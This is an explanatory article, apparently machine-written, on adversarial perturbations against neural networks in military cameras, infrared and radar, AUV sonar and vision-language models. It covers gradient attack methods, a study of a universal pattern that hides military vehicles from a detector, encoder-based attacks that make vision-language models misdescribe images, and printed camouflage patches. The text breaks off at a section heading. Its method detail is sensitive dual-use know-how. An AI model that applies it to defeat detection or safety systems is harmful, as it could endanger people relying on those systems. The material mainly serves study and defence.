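# Adversarial perturbations against underwater autonomous vehicles and military machine vision

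## How small changes to an input mislead a neural network

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a neural network, computed to make the network give a wrong answer. In a photograph, it may shift each pixel by only one or two of the 255 steps between black and white, too little for a person to notice, and still turn a correct answer into a wrong one given with high confidence. This matters most where software acts on sensor data before a person sees it. Autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs) are untethered robots that navigate without continuous human control, and some now run neural networks on board to interpret sonar images and adjust their course. Armed forces use related networks to find vehicles, ships and people in camera and radar images. Most of the basic research concerns ordinary photographs, and the definitions and methods below come from that work.

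*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered in this way. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the earliest known attacks of this kind to 1988. It also lists work on spam filters in 2004, and credits a separate group with finding much the same method as Szegedy and colleagues in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a fast way to compute perturbations and gave the first influential explanation of why they work. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the present form of the repeated-step attack that researchers still use as a standard test.

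### Classifiers, detectors, losses and gradients

A neural network classifier sorts an input into one of a fixed list of classes. The input is a list of numbers. A grey image, for example, has one brightness value per pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers. The last layer gives one score per class, and the network outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which they tie for the highest score.

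An object detector locates objects and classifies them. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles, describes a detector's output as a set of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Software normally discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold, so an attacker can hide an object from the detector by lowering that score, without making the detector mistake it for something else. An attacker can also try to cause a wrong label or boxes where there is no object. Researchers usually grade detectors by mean average precision (mAP), a number from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.

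The loss is a number that measures how badly an output fits the right answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

During training, software calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly, and then adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the loss. The same calculation, carried back to the input, shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the loss. An attacker uses this to change the pixels in the direction that increases the loss, without changing the weights.

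### How to measure a perturbation

Write the original input as $x$, its correct class as $y$, the network as $f$ and the perturbation as $\delta$. The attacker wants

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. It means nothing until one says how to measure the change, and two measures dominate:

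$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, with each pixel treated as a coordinate. If every pixel in a 250,000-pixel image changes by 2/255, the L-infinity size is 0.008 and the L2 size is 3.9. If only one pixel changes, from black to white, both sizes are 1. A limit on L-infinity therefore allows a faint change to every pixel, while a limit on L2 also allows a strong change to a few pixels.

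*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that neither measure is a perfect model of human perception, though each makes the attacker's limits explicit. For example, sliding a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance by either measure, but nobody would notice the change.

A common limit on perturbations to small colour photographs is 8/255 in L-infinity. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives an example of a standard network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy at that limit, the share of test images it still classifies correctly when an attacker may choose the perturbation, is 0%. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed where the ones tried have failed.

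### Two gradient methods

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\nabla_x L$ is the list of slopes, one per pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Every pixel with a nonzero slope then moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. If the slopes stay constant over the step, no other change within the same L-infinity budget raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and gave a simple one-layer classifier an error rate of 99.9%. Their budget was large, at 0.25 of the full brightness range. They defended this by noting that the digits are nearly pure black and white and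 people can still read them.

Slopes do change along the way, so Mądry and colleagues replaced the single leap with a series of shorter steps. This is projected gradient descent:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size and $t$ counts the steps. The method is called "descent" even though it climbs the loss, because it descends the loss with its sign reversed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) describes a typical run against a small network that classifies images of clothing. The attack begins at a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the slopes there and moves each pixel by a quarter of the budget. If a pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ pulls it back to the limit, and a last operation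 clips any value outside the valid range of 0 to 1. The attack takes 20 such steps, computing new slopes each time. The steps add up to five times the budget, so the search can cross the allowed region and still change direction.

To measure robustness, Durgule ran the attack from three random starts, in case a search got stuck, and kept the worst result for each image. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that no other method relying only on gradients would do much better. Experiments support this conjecture well, but it remains unproven.

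Both formulas push the network away from the right answer but don't control which wrong answer it gives. In a targeted attack, which aims at a chosen wrong class, the attacker replaces $y$ with that class and changes the input to decrease the loss instead of increasing it.

### A linear example

A model with a single layer shows why such small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "ship" if the total is above zero and "no ship" if it is below. Suppose the image has 250,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and each pixel may change by 2/255, or about 0.0078.

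An attacker who knows the weights raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one, or does the reverse to push the score down. Each pixel moves the score by only 0.001 × 0.0078, less than a hundred-thousandth. But all 250,000 of these tiny pushes go the same way:

$$250{,}000 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 1.96 .$$

An image that scored a comfortable +1 now scores −0.96, and the ship is gone.

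Now let a coin toss decide whether each pixel goes up or down. The pushes are as large as before, but about half of them cancel the other half. What typically remains of $n$ random pushes is the square root of $n$, here 500 of them instead of 250,000:

$$\sqrt{250{,}000} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 0.004 .$$

The random perturbation moves the score 500 times less than the aligned one, although the two differ only in direction. They have exactly the same size by L-infinity and by L2, and to a person they would look like the same faint grain. Even the most effective of a billion random perturbations would probably move the score by less than 0.03. For stronger random noise to match the aligned change, each pixel would have to move by almost four times the whole range from black to white, which is impossible.

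The gap is the square root of the number of pixels, so it widens with resolution. It is about 28 for a 28-by-28-pixel digit and 1,000 for a one-megapixel image. Goodfellow and colleagues show that if the weights have average size $m$, the aligned change moves the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows in proportion to $n$ even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same.

Experiments on real networks support this. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbations that would make small networks misclassify every training digit. For a network with two hidden layers, these averaged 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused that network no errors. When the noise was ten times stronger, people could hardly read the digits, but classification was still correct about half the time.

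This is why performing well in rough conditions is no evidence that a classifier can resist attack. A sonar classifier that copes with speckle and engine noise has handled random changes to its input, not changes chosen to mislead it. Training on random noise also does little to help. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits in which every pixel had been randomly changed by the maximum amount allowed in the attack, it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

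### How far the linear account reaches

Close to any given input, a deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum, with the gradient as the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this approximation is good enough to fully explain why small changes to an input mislead the network, because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easy.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that, in a convolutional network (the standard type for images) with random weights, a single gradient step flips the network's yes-or-no answer with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the step's length relative to the input is of the order of one over the square root of the number of input values. The proof shows that the output is unlikely to be far from zero, that the gradient is unlikely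 to be small, and that the gradient hardly changes over the short distance needed to push the output past zero. This last result makes the linear account exact. The theorem covers only untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth non-linear functions, which excludes ReLU, a function with a sharp corner at zero that many practical networks use.

Measurements on trained networks contradict a strict reading of the linear account. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) followed the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient version and found that it crossed many such regions, and tended to cross more than a line of equal length in a random direction did. The gradient at the starting image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average.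 Mądry and colleagues had already found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the initial gradient, which should be impossible if the loss were linear. Salvatore and colleagues add that linearity does not easily explain why many small steps work better than one large one.

The argument that many small changes add up to a large effect still holds, because an attack doesn't need constant slopes. Projected gradient descent recomputes the slopes at each step, so it can find these changes even where the surface bends. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* was also right that the attacker has plenty of room. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that a random search would miss. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this on 100 small colour photographs in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each photograph,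 they found the shortest perturbation that reached a decision boundary, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on through 50 directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly, and the boundary also stayed close in most combinations of these directions, so an attacker who slightly misses the ideal direction will often still succeed.

Researchers still disagree about why trained networks have boundaries so close to ordinary images. Salvatore and colleagues attribute it to dimension. For the same kind of small photograph, made up of 3,072 numbers, the region of inputs that a standard network confidently assigns to one class spans about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of that class occupy roughly 20. Every image therefore lies near every class. Among the 18 networks they compared, those with smaller regions resisted attack better, although this correlation doesn't show which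 property produces the other. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes instead that networks represent more features in a layer than it has dimensions, and that the overlaps between features determine which directions are sensitive.

### What does not count as an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation changes the input to a model that has already been trained. NIST calls this kind of attack evasion and distinguishes it from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, so the model is faulty from the start. A backdoor attack can combine the two by poisoning the training data so that the model fails whenever a certain pattern appears in an input.

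Jamming overwhelms a sensor with energy so that the real signal is lost. It needs power but no knowledge of any neural network, and the operator will usually notice that something is wrong. False navigation signals, such as counterfeit satellite positions, mislead the vehicle about where it is, so Khan and colleagues list them under localisation, separately from object detection. Jamming and adversarial perturbations can sometimes use the same equipment. An underwater loudspeaker that plays loud noise is a jammer, but it would deliver an adversarial perturbation if it played a quiet waveform computed against a particular classifier.

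Muddy water, an unfamiliar seabed or a different make of sonar can produce inputs unlike the training data, and models fail on these fairly often even without an attacker. Such failures may be more common than attacks, but nobody has selected the inputs to cause the worst error, as an attacker would try to do.

Plain disguise is also different from adversarial perturbation. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 cases that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, without computing any gradients. Camouflage nets and decoys are similar forms of disguise, and a military attacker would presumably compare them with more sophisticated methods.

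### What the attacker knows and what he can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully, including its weights, and can compute exact gradients. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because it shows the worst case. A grey-box attacker knows only part of the system, perhaps the network's design but not its weights.

A black-box attacker can use only the model's outputs or a substitute model. If the outputs include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the slopes by changing the input and measuring how the scores change. If the model returns only the final label, the attacker can still search along the decision boundary. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is practical against a web service but difficult against an underwater vehicle, which doesn't accept queries from outsiders.

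The attacker is then more likely to use a substitute. He trains his own model for the same task, computes a white-box perturbation on it, and hopes the perturbation will transfer, meaning that it will also fool a model other than the one it came from. Transfer does occur, but its success rate varies. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, perturbations that always fooled the two-layer network they came from caused errors on only 6.6% of images in a slightly wider network. Perturbations from a crude linear classifier were more than twice as large and caused errors on 48.1% of images in the original two-layer network. The first set were only just strong enough to fool their own model, so 6.6% is not an upper limit on transfer. Goodfellow and colleagues think perturbations transfer because different models learn similar things from the same task. They found that when a deep network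 and a simple linear model both misread an adversarial digit, the two gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. An attacker with digital access can change recorded sensor data pixel by pixel, for instance on a data link or in storage. With physical access, he can change only the scene, and his pattern has to work despite variations in distance, viewing angle and lighting, and despite the sensor's own distortions. Well-known examples are printed spectacle frames used against face recognition and stickers on road signs. A visible pattern of this kind, made to mislead wherever it appears in view, is called an adversarial patch. To make a physical pattern reliable under these conditions, attackers compute it over many simulated views at once. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images, so the attacker does not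 have to compute a new one for every frame.

Attacks have the most dramatic effects, and are easiest to set up in a laboratory, when the attacker knows the model's internals (white-box knowledge) and can alter its input data directly (digital access). These conditions are also the hardest for a real adversary to meet, and one who could rewrite a vehicle's sensor data at will could often do damage by simpler means.

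### The sensors

Visible-light cameras record reflected light, usually in three colour channels. Military detectors search for vehicles, vessels and people in images taken from drones, aircraft, ships and ground vehicles. Cameras are useful under water only at close range, because water dims and scatters light and suspended mud further reduces visibility. AUVs therefore use them for close work, such as inspecting structures or confirming sonar detections.

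Thermal infrared cameras record the heat that surfaces give off, normally as a single grey channel. They work in complete darkness, and a warm engine or a human body stands out against a cool background. Armed forces use them for surveillance and targeting at night. Water absorbs infrared radiation over a very short distance, so these cameras are useful only above the surface.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes collected along its path to get the fine detail of a much longer antenna. It works through cloud and at night. The image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but brightness depends on how strongly a surface reflects radar, and metal corners appear bright. Military classifiers use SAR images to tell types of vehicle apart and to find ships at sea. Water quickly absorbs radio waves, so a submerged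 AUV cannot use radar or satellite navigation.

Sound travels well in water, so underwater vehicles use sonar. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (Aubard, Madureira and colleagues, 2024) describes the main types. Side-scan sonar sends pulses to the left and right of the vehicle and builds an image of the seabed line by line as the vehicle moves, usually with a blank strip, the nadir gap, directly below. Because this image shows ground the vehicle has already passed, an AUV also needs a forward-looking sonar to avoid obstacles. It measures depth with an echo sounder that points down. Higher frequencies give sharper images over shorter distances. Even without an attack, the images contain noise from the vehicle's own machinery, echoes off the surface and the bottom, other sonars, marine life and the speckle inherent in sonar imaging. Neural networks search side-scan images for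 mines and wrecks. For a long time they did this only after the vehicle had returned, but some now run on board, so the AUV can change its route in response to what they detect.

Passive listening uses underwater microphones, called hydrophones, and emits no sound that would reveal the listener. Software commonly turns the recorded sound into a spectrogram, an image of how its frequencies change over time, which a classifier then processes much as it would a photograph. Aubard and colleagues note that passive listening is used to monitor coastlines, where networks identify vessels by their noise. Navies also use it to listen for submarines and surface ships from fixed arrays, other vessels and AUVs. An attacker with digital access could alter the spectrogram directly, but one without it would have to add sound to the water, and the sea would change that sound before it reached the hydrophone.

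## Imperceptible changes to camera and infrared images

Images from military cameras often go to a person as well as to a neural network, so an attacker who alters them has to mislead the network without alerting the person. Researchers usually call a perturbation "imperceptible" if it stays within a small pixel limit, most often 8/255. But a change that a casual viewer misses may look odd to an operator who knows the camera well, and a program that analyses the frequencies in the image may easily detect it. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers on attacks in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* and found that 27 measured perturbations by pixel distance. About half of those did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that pixel distance matches human perception.

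### How visible is 8/255?

A perturbation limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change a pixel with a grey value of 120 to any value from 112 to 128, about 3% of the full range in either direction. In a colour image, the limit applies separately to red, green and blue.

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a test of how often people notice such changes. Online workers saw one photograph for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then a second photograph, and said whether the two were the same. They called 7% of pairs different when the perturbation was 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the result at 2/255 was only slightly above this error rate, but many viewers could see the change at 8/255. The perturbations were computed against classifiers hardened by adversarial training, and those computed against ordinary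 classifiers could be easier or harder to spot.

A pixel limit is a rough proxy for visibility because people don't judge pixels one at a time. Sen and colleagues had online workers press a key to strengthen a change step by step until they noticed it. Of the 68 participants, 42 passed all the attention checks. On a picture of a cat, they typically noticed a change to a small central rectangle at 35 grey levels, but a change to a much larger square at only 12. Position also mattered. The typical threshold was 62 levels for a change to 288 red values scattered at random, but 37 for a change to the same number around the cat's eyes. On a picture of a panda, people noticed a change to a central square sooner than a change to the whole image, probably because the square had visible edges. The usual pixel distances can't account for that, since they all count the change to the whole image as larger.

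*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the related point that these distances weight every pixel equally, although edges and prominent regions matter more to people. Other measures have had mixed results. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, a distance computed from an image classifier's internal layers had a correlation of 0.94 with how often viewers noticed a change. Sen and colleagues found that a distance computed from only the last hidden layer of a different network matched their participants' judgements less well than the better pixel distances did.

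### A pattern that hides vehicles

The Dutch research organisation TNO tested a perturbation of this size on military footage. *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) used a public database of videos of nine vehicles. Seven were Soviet military types, including a T-72 tank and a self-propelled gun, and the other two were a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle 100 metres across, so the cameras recorded it from all sides, at eight distances from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The three sets of videos covered visible light by day, and mid-wave infrared (a band of heat radiation) by day and by night.

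For each set, the researchers trained a separate copy of YOLOv3, an object detector from 2018. They then computed a universal perturbation against that copy and laid it over the whole of every frame. They call the perturbation a "patch", but it has little in common with the visible printed patches that other researchers attach to objects.

YOLOv3 gives each candidate box an objectness score, its estimate of the probability that the box contains any object at all. To make detections vanish, the attacker computes the loss as if the correct list of objects for every frame were empty. The loss is then low only if the detector finds nothing, so he changes the pattern to reduce it. If $n_t$ is the pattern after $t$ steps, $x_t$ the video frame used at that step, $W$ the fixed weights and $\varnothing$ the empty list, each step is

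$$n_{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big[\,n_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{n} L(x_t + n_t;\ \varnothing,\ W)\big)\big].$$

This is targeted projected gradient descent, with an empty scene as the target. Unlike in an attack on a single image, the frame $x$ changes while the pattern carries over, so adjustments that help in only one frame tend to cancel out, and those that lower the scores in most frames build up. The researchers also mirrored, shifted and zoomed the frames and varied their brightness, which helped keep the pattern from depending on a vehicle's exact position or size. A convolutional detector applies the same weights all over the image, which probably helps the attacker because a texture that suppresses detections in one place can do so elsewhere.

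To choose a budget, van Lier and colleagues trained patterns of different strengths against the daytime infrared detector. The first row shows the detector's performance with no pattern.

| Budget | mAP | Objects found | Detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 70% | 72% |
| 4/255 | 0.39 | 72% | 85% |
| 5/255 | 0.18 | 14% | 17% |
| 6/255 | 0.16 | 37% | 67% |
| 7/255 | 0.04 | 21% | 40% |
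| 8/255 | 0.03 | 4% | 9% |
| 9/255 | 0.03 | 6% | 27% |
| 11/255 | 0.00 | 2% | 2% |

The fall in mAP can make a weak pattern look more effective than it is. At 4/255, mAP dropped by a third, but the detector found as many objects as before. At 6/255, mAP dropped by almost three-quarters, but the detector still found 37% of objects. If those detections were spread through the videos, software that follows objects from frame to frame could have picked up many of the vehicles. Nearly all detections disappeared only at 8/255. The detector found fewer objects at 5/255 than at 6/255, which suggests that training the patterns again would shift these figures somewhat.

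### Who would notice the pattern

Van Lier and colleagues chose 8/255 because they thought the pattern became more visible from 9/255 upwards. They judged this by eye, without a panel of viewers. They say that untrained people would not notice the pattern but that trained operators might, and they tested neither group.

Operators have some advantages over the online workers in the photograph test. They know what their camera's images normally look like, and in a video the fixed pattern would stay still while the scene moved behind it, like dirt on a window. They may also turn up the contrast. If a low-contrast infrared scene occupies only a quarter of the brightness range and the display stretches it to fill the whole range, a change of 8 grey levels becomes one of 32. But operators have no clean copy for comparison, and they may be watching several screens at once.

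A program would probably find the pattern more easily. The pattern varies sharply from one pixel to the next, which adds high frequencies that a camera's optics would normally blur away. Van Lier and colleagues expect these frequencies to show up in a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into its frequencies, and to make losslessly compressed files larger. They suggest checking for either effect to detect an attack, but they didn't test either method.

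### Controls, distances and unseen vehicles

To check that the detector was not just failing on noisy images, the researchers replaced the trained pattern with random noise under the same 8/255 limit. The noise reduced mAP by about 1%, compared with 89% for the trained pattern. They also randomly rearranged the trained pattern's values, which reduced mAP by 16%. This shuffled pattern is probably the fairer comparison, because the random noise was probably weaker overall. Uniform noise spreads its values between −8 and +8 levels, whereas training by the sign of the gradient tends to push many pixels to the limit. Even compared with the shuffled pattern, most of the trained pattern's effect depended on how its values were arranged.

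To test the effect of distance, they trained the pattern only on videos taken at 1,500 metres. At the seven other distances, average mAP fell from 0.55 to 0.07. The starting figure is lower than the 0.59 in the table above, apparently because it excludes the videos at 1,500 metres, where the detector did well. The reductions ranged from 78% at 2,500 metres to 100% at 4,500 metres, though at 4,500 metres the detector had scored only 0.10 even without the pattern.

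The test on vehicle type used a pattern trained on two vehicles, the armoured BMP-2 and the SUV, and applied it to the other seven. Average mAP fell from 0.62 to 0.02 in daytime infrared, from 0.63 to 0.08 in night-time infrared and from 0.70 to 0.19 in visible light. The visible-light detector was least affected, and still scored 0.41 on the BTR-70 personnel carrier, down from 0.92.

The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% in both tests. This is consistent with the tabulated results for vehicle type in daytime infrared, where the mean and median of the seven reductions are both 97%. For distance, the tabulated mean is 89% and the median only 90%, so the abstract's figure probably comes from a different grouping of the results, perhaps by individual video.

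These tests show that an attacker doesn't need footage of every vehicle at every range, but they are weaker evidence that the pattern would work in new surroundings. The researchers left some vehicles out when making the pattern, but the detector had trained on all nine. They also measured performance on every frame of the videos that had supplied the detector's training frames. There was no rain or haze, and they did not test the pattern at another site.

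### From one sensor to another

Van Lier and colleagues then applied each pattern to the other two sets of videos. The table gives the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern trained on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
| Visible, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

The visible-light pattern had almost no effect on infrared images. By day it caused a 7% reduction, less than the 16% that the shuffled infrared pattern caused in the earlier control. Infrared patterns did more damage to visible images than visible patterns did to infrared images, and the researchers do not explain why. Patterns also lost more than half their effect between day and night, even though both sets were mid-wave infrared.

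Each set of videos had its own detector, so moving a pattern to another set changed the model as well as the images. The pattern may have lost some of its effect because perturbations are hard to transfer between models with different weights, and not only because visible and infrared images differ. Training one detector on all three sets and attacking it would separate the two causes. The experiment shows that an attacker facing two cameras with separately trained detectors would probably need two patterns, but a shared detector might not have the same protection.

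### What the attacker needs

An attacker needs full knowledge of the detector to compute the pattern and digital access to the image stream to apply it. Van Lier and colleagues mention insiders, stolen or captured equipment, tampering during maintenance and compromised suppliers as possible routes. They think such an attack is unlikely to succeed against a well-protected military system but could have severe consequences.

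An attacker with the access needed to add a universal pattern could also freeze or replace the video, but the pattern leaves the operator with a normal, live picture. If it suppresses every detection, though, an operator used to seeing boxes around people and civilian cars may wonder why the boxes have gone. The pattern would also have no effect on software that finds moving objects without a neural network.

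The data format may be a further obstacle. The infrared and visible videos were grey, but YOLOv3 expects three colour channels, so the researchers copied each image into all three. The pattern they trained also has three channels. If those channels differ, a grey video stream could not carry the pattern, and the attacker would have to insert it after the software has copied the images.

### Newer detectors

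YOLOv3 was six years old when TNO published its study, and van Lier and colleagues say they don't know how well the pattern would work on more accurate detectors. Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from ships in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*. They used the same family of attacks and the same 8/255 limit, but aimed to create false ships instead of hiding real ones, and computed a new perturbation for each image. They trained two sizes each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 on seven combinations of three public image collections, which gave 42 detectors. They then used each detector to attack all 42, including itself, for a total of 1,764 pairs.

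On average, mAP fell by only about 9% to 11%, depending on the design of the detector used to compute the perturbations. That average includes the 42 cases in which the perturbations were tested on the same detector used to compute them, which were generally the most effective. When the attacker's detector and the target shared no training images, mAP fell by an average of 2% to 7%, depending on which image collection the attacker's detector had trained on, and the YOLO version made no significant difference.

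These numbers may understate the nuisance to an operator, because low-confidence false boxes reduce mAP very little. They also don't show that newer detectors can resist an attacker who knows them fully. As in TNO's results across sensors, the attack lost most of its effect when the attacker's detector was trained on different images from the target's.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question, and answers in words. Its vision encoder converts the image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a language model uses to write the answer. An attacker can alter the image until its embedding resembles that of a different picture, without changing the language model.

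Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), of the French defence company Thales, did this with full access to the encoder in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. In a single illustration, they made a small open model describe a tank as an ambulance without changing any pixel by more than 0.05 of the full range, or about 13 grey levels. Their main test used 1,000 everyday photographs, each paired at random with another photograph as the target, and attacked four open models. At the same limit, the descriptions matched the target in 2% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. When any wrong description counted, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time. Another language model judged whether two descriptions differed in meaning, and the paper gives no result for random noise of the same size, so it is hard to tell how many of those differences would have appeared without an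 attack.

The method also needs little computing time. On one of the models, computing a perturbation through the encoder alone took about 100 seconds on a single high-end processor, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

In *GeoThreat*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) attacked models without access to them. They altered overhead images of different kinds of land, limiting the changes to 16/255, twice TNO's limit. They used five versions of CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match images with captions, as substitutes for the target models. They adjusted each image until all five encoders placed it close to an image of another kind of land, both overall and in its details. GPT-5-mini, a commercial OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, then gave a description matching the chosen image 50% of the time in one test and 71% in another.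 For GeoChat, an open model built for overhead images, the rates in the same tests were 72% and 75%. An older attack using the same five substitutes succeeded against GPT-5-mini only 9% and 18% of the time, so the improvement came from the method.

This transfer is much stronger than what Manasut and colleagues found between ship detectors, probably because many vision-language models contain CLIP or a similar encoder. An attacker can study such an encoder without seeing the target model, so full knowledge of the target may no longer be necessary for these models. The attacker would still need access to the image data and would have to compute a new perturbation for every image in 300 steps through five encoders, which is much harder to do on live video than adding one fixed pattern. Fu and colleagues did not test military targets.

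A universal pattern would avoid that computation. In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained one on a single CLIP model to resemble turbulence in warm air, and applied it to infrared images taken from above. It changed the predicted type of scene in 48.5% of cases across five CLIP-type models. But the perturbation limit was 100/255, or 39% of the full brightness range, which is far from imperceptible. In a smaller test, the success rate fell from 42.2% at that limit to 12.9% at 20/255, which is still more than double TNO's limit. Some of the images may not have been infrared, because Su and colleagues selected them from general collections by removing files whose names or metadata indicated colour.

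At such a large size, the effect of an adversarial pattern is also hard to separate from that of a badly degraded image. On Qwen2.5-VL, one of six vision-language models in the study, the pattern reduced the accuracy of scene descriptions from 35% to 22%. Simulated stripes like those from a faulty infrared sensor reduced it to 21%, under the same size limit and without being optimized against any model.

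## Printed patches and painted patterns on military objects

The attacks on camera images described so far all need digital access. An army that wants to hide its aircraft or trucks rarely has that access to the enemy's drones, but it can paint or cover them with a pattern that the enemy's cameras will record. It then loses control over individual pixels, because ink, distance, viewing angle, light and weather all alter the pattern before it reaches the model.

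### Fewer pixels, stronger changes

A patch doesn't have to be faint, which gives the attacker a lot of power on paper. Take the linear ship detector from the earlier example, with 250,000 pixels and weights of +0.001 or −0.001. A change of 2/255 to every pixel moved its score by 1.96. Suppose the attacker instead controls a square covering 4% of the image, or 10,000 pixels, and can turn each one from mid-grey to black or white. The score can then move by

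$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.5 = 5 .$$

This assumes that each pixel can differ sharply from its neighbours, but a distant camera would blur that fine detail. If blurring gives each block of 10 by 10 pixels a single colour, and positive and negative weights are mixed at random within the block, most of the 100 pushes cancel. Typically about 8 remain, and the whole patch moves the score by only 0.4. Trained networks also respond to larger shapes, so blurring would probably weaken a patch less against them, but the attacker still has to rely on coarse features.

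A printed patch loses detail in the camera's image as distance increases. For a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, looking straight down from 30 metres, a printed square one metre wide is about 55 pixels across, or about 3,000 pixels in total. From 120 metres, the same square is 14 pixels across, or about 190 in total. A longer lens would restore the detail, but the attacker doesn't control which lens the camera uses.

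Printers also cannot reproduce many of the saturated colours that a screen can show. Shadow and glare change how the printed colours look, dirt covers them, and viewing the pattern at an angle squashes it. A camera on the far side of the vehicle may not see the pattern at all.

### Computing one pattern for many views

Attackers deal with this variation by simulating it while they compute the pattern. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets From Computer Vision Enabled Technologies*, give the general formula, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2017 to make a classifier report a chosen class. To hide an object from a detector, the attacker can write it as

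$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\,s\big(A(p, x, l, t)\big)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the patch, $x$ a photograph, $l$ a position in it and $t$ a random change to the patch, such as a rotation or a different size or brightness. The function $A$ applies $t$ to the patch and pastes it into the photograph at $l$. The confidence with which the detector reports the object is $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these random choices.

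In each round, the software picks a few photographs and a few random changes, pastes in the current patch, and runs the detector. It then carries the gradient back through the pasting step and adjusts the patch's colours. As with TNO's universal pattern, details that help in only one view mostly cancel out over thousands of rounds. The resulting patch is usually weaker in any single view than one computed for that view alone. Its reliability also depends on how well the simulation matches real conditions. If the attacker simulates rotation and blur but not wet paint, the patch is not optimised for rain.

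### Aircraft seen from above

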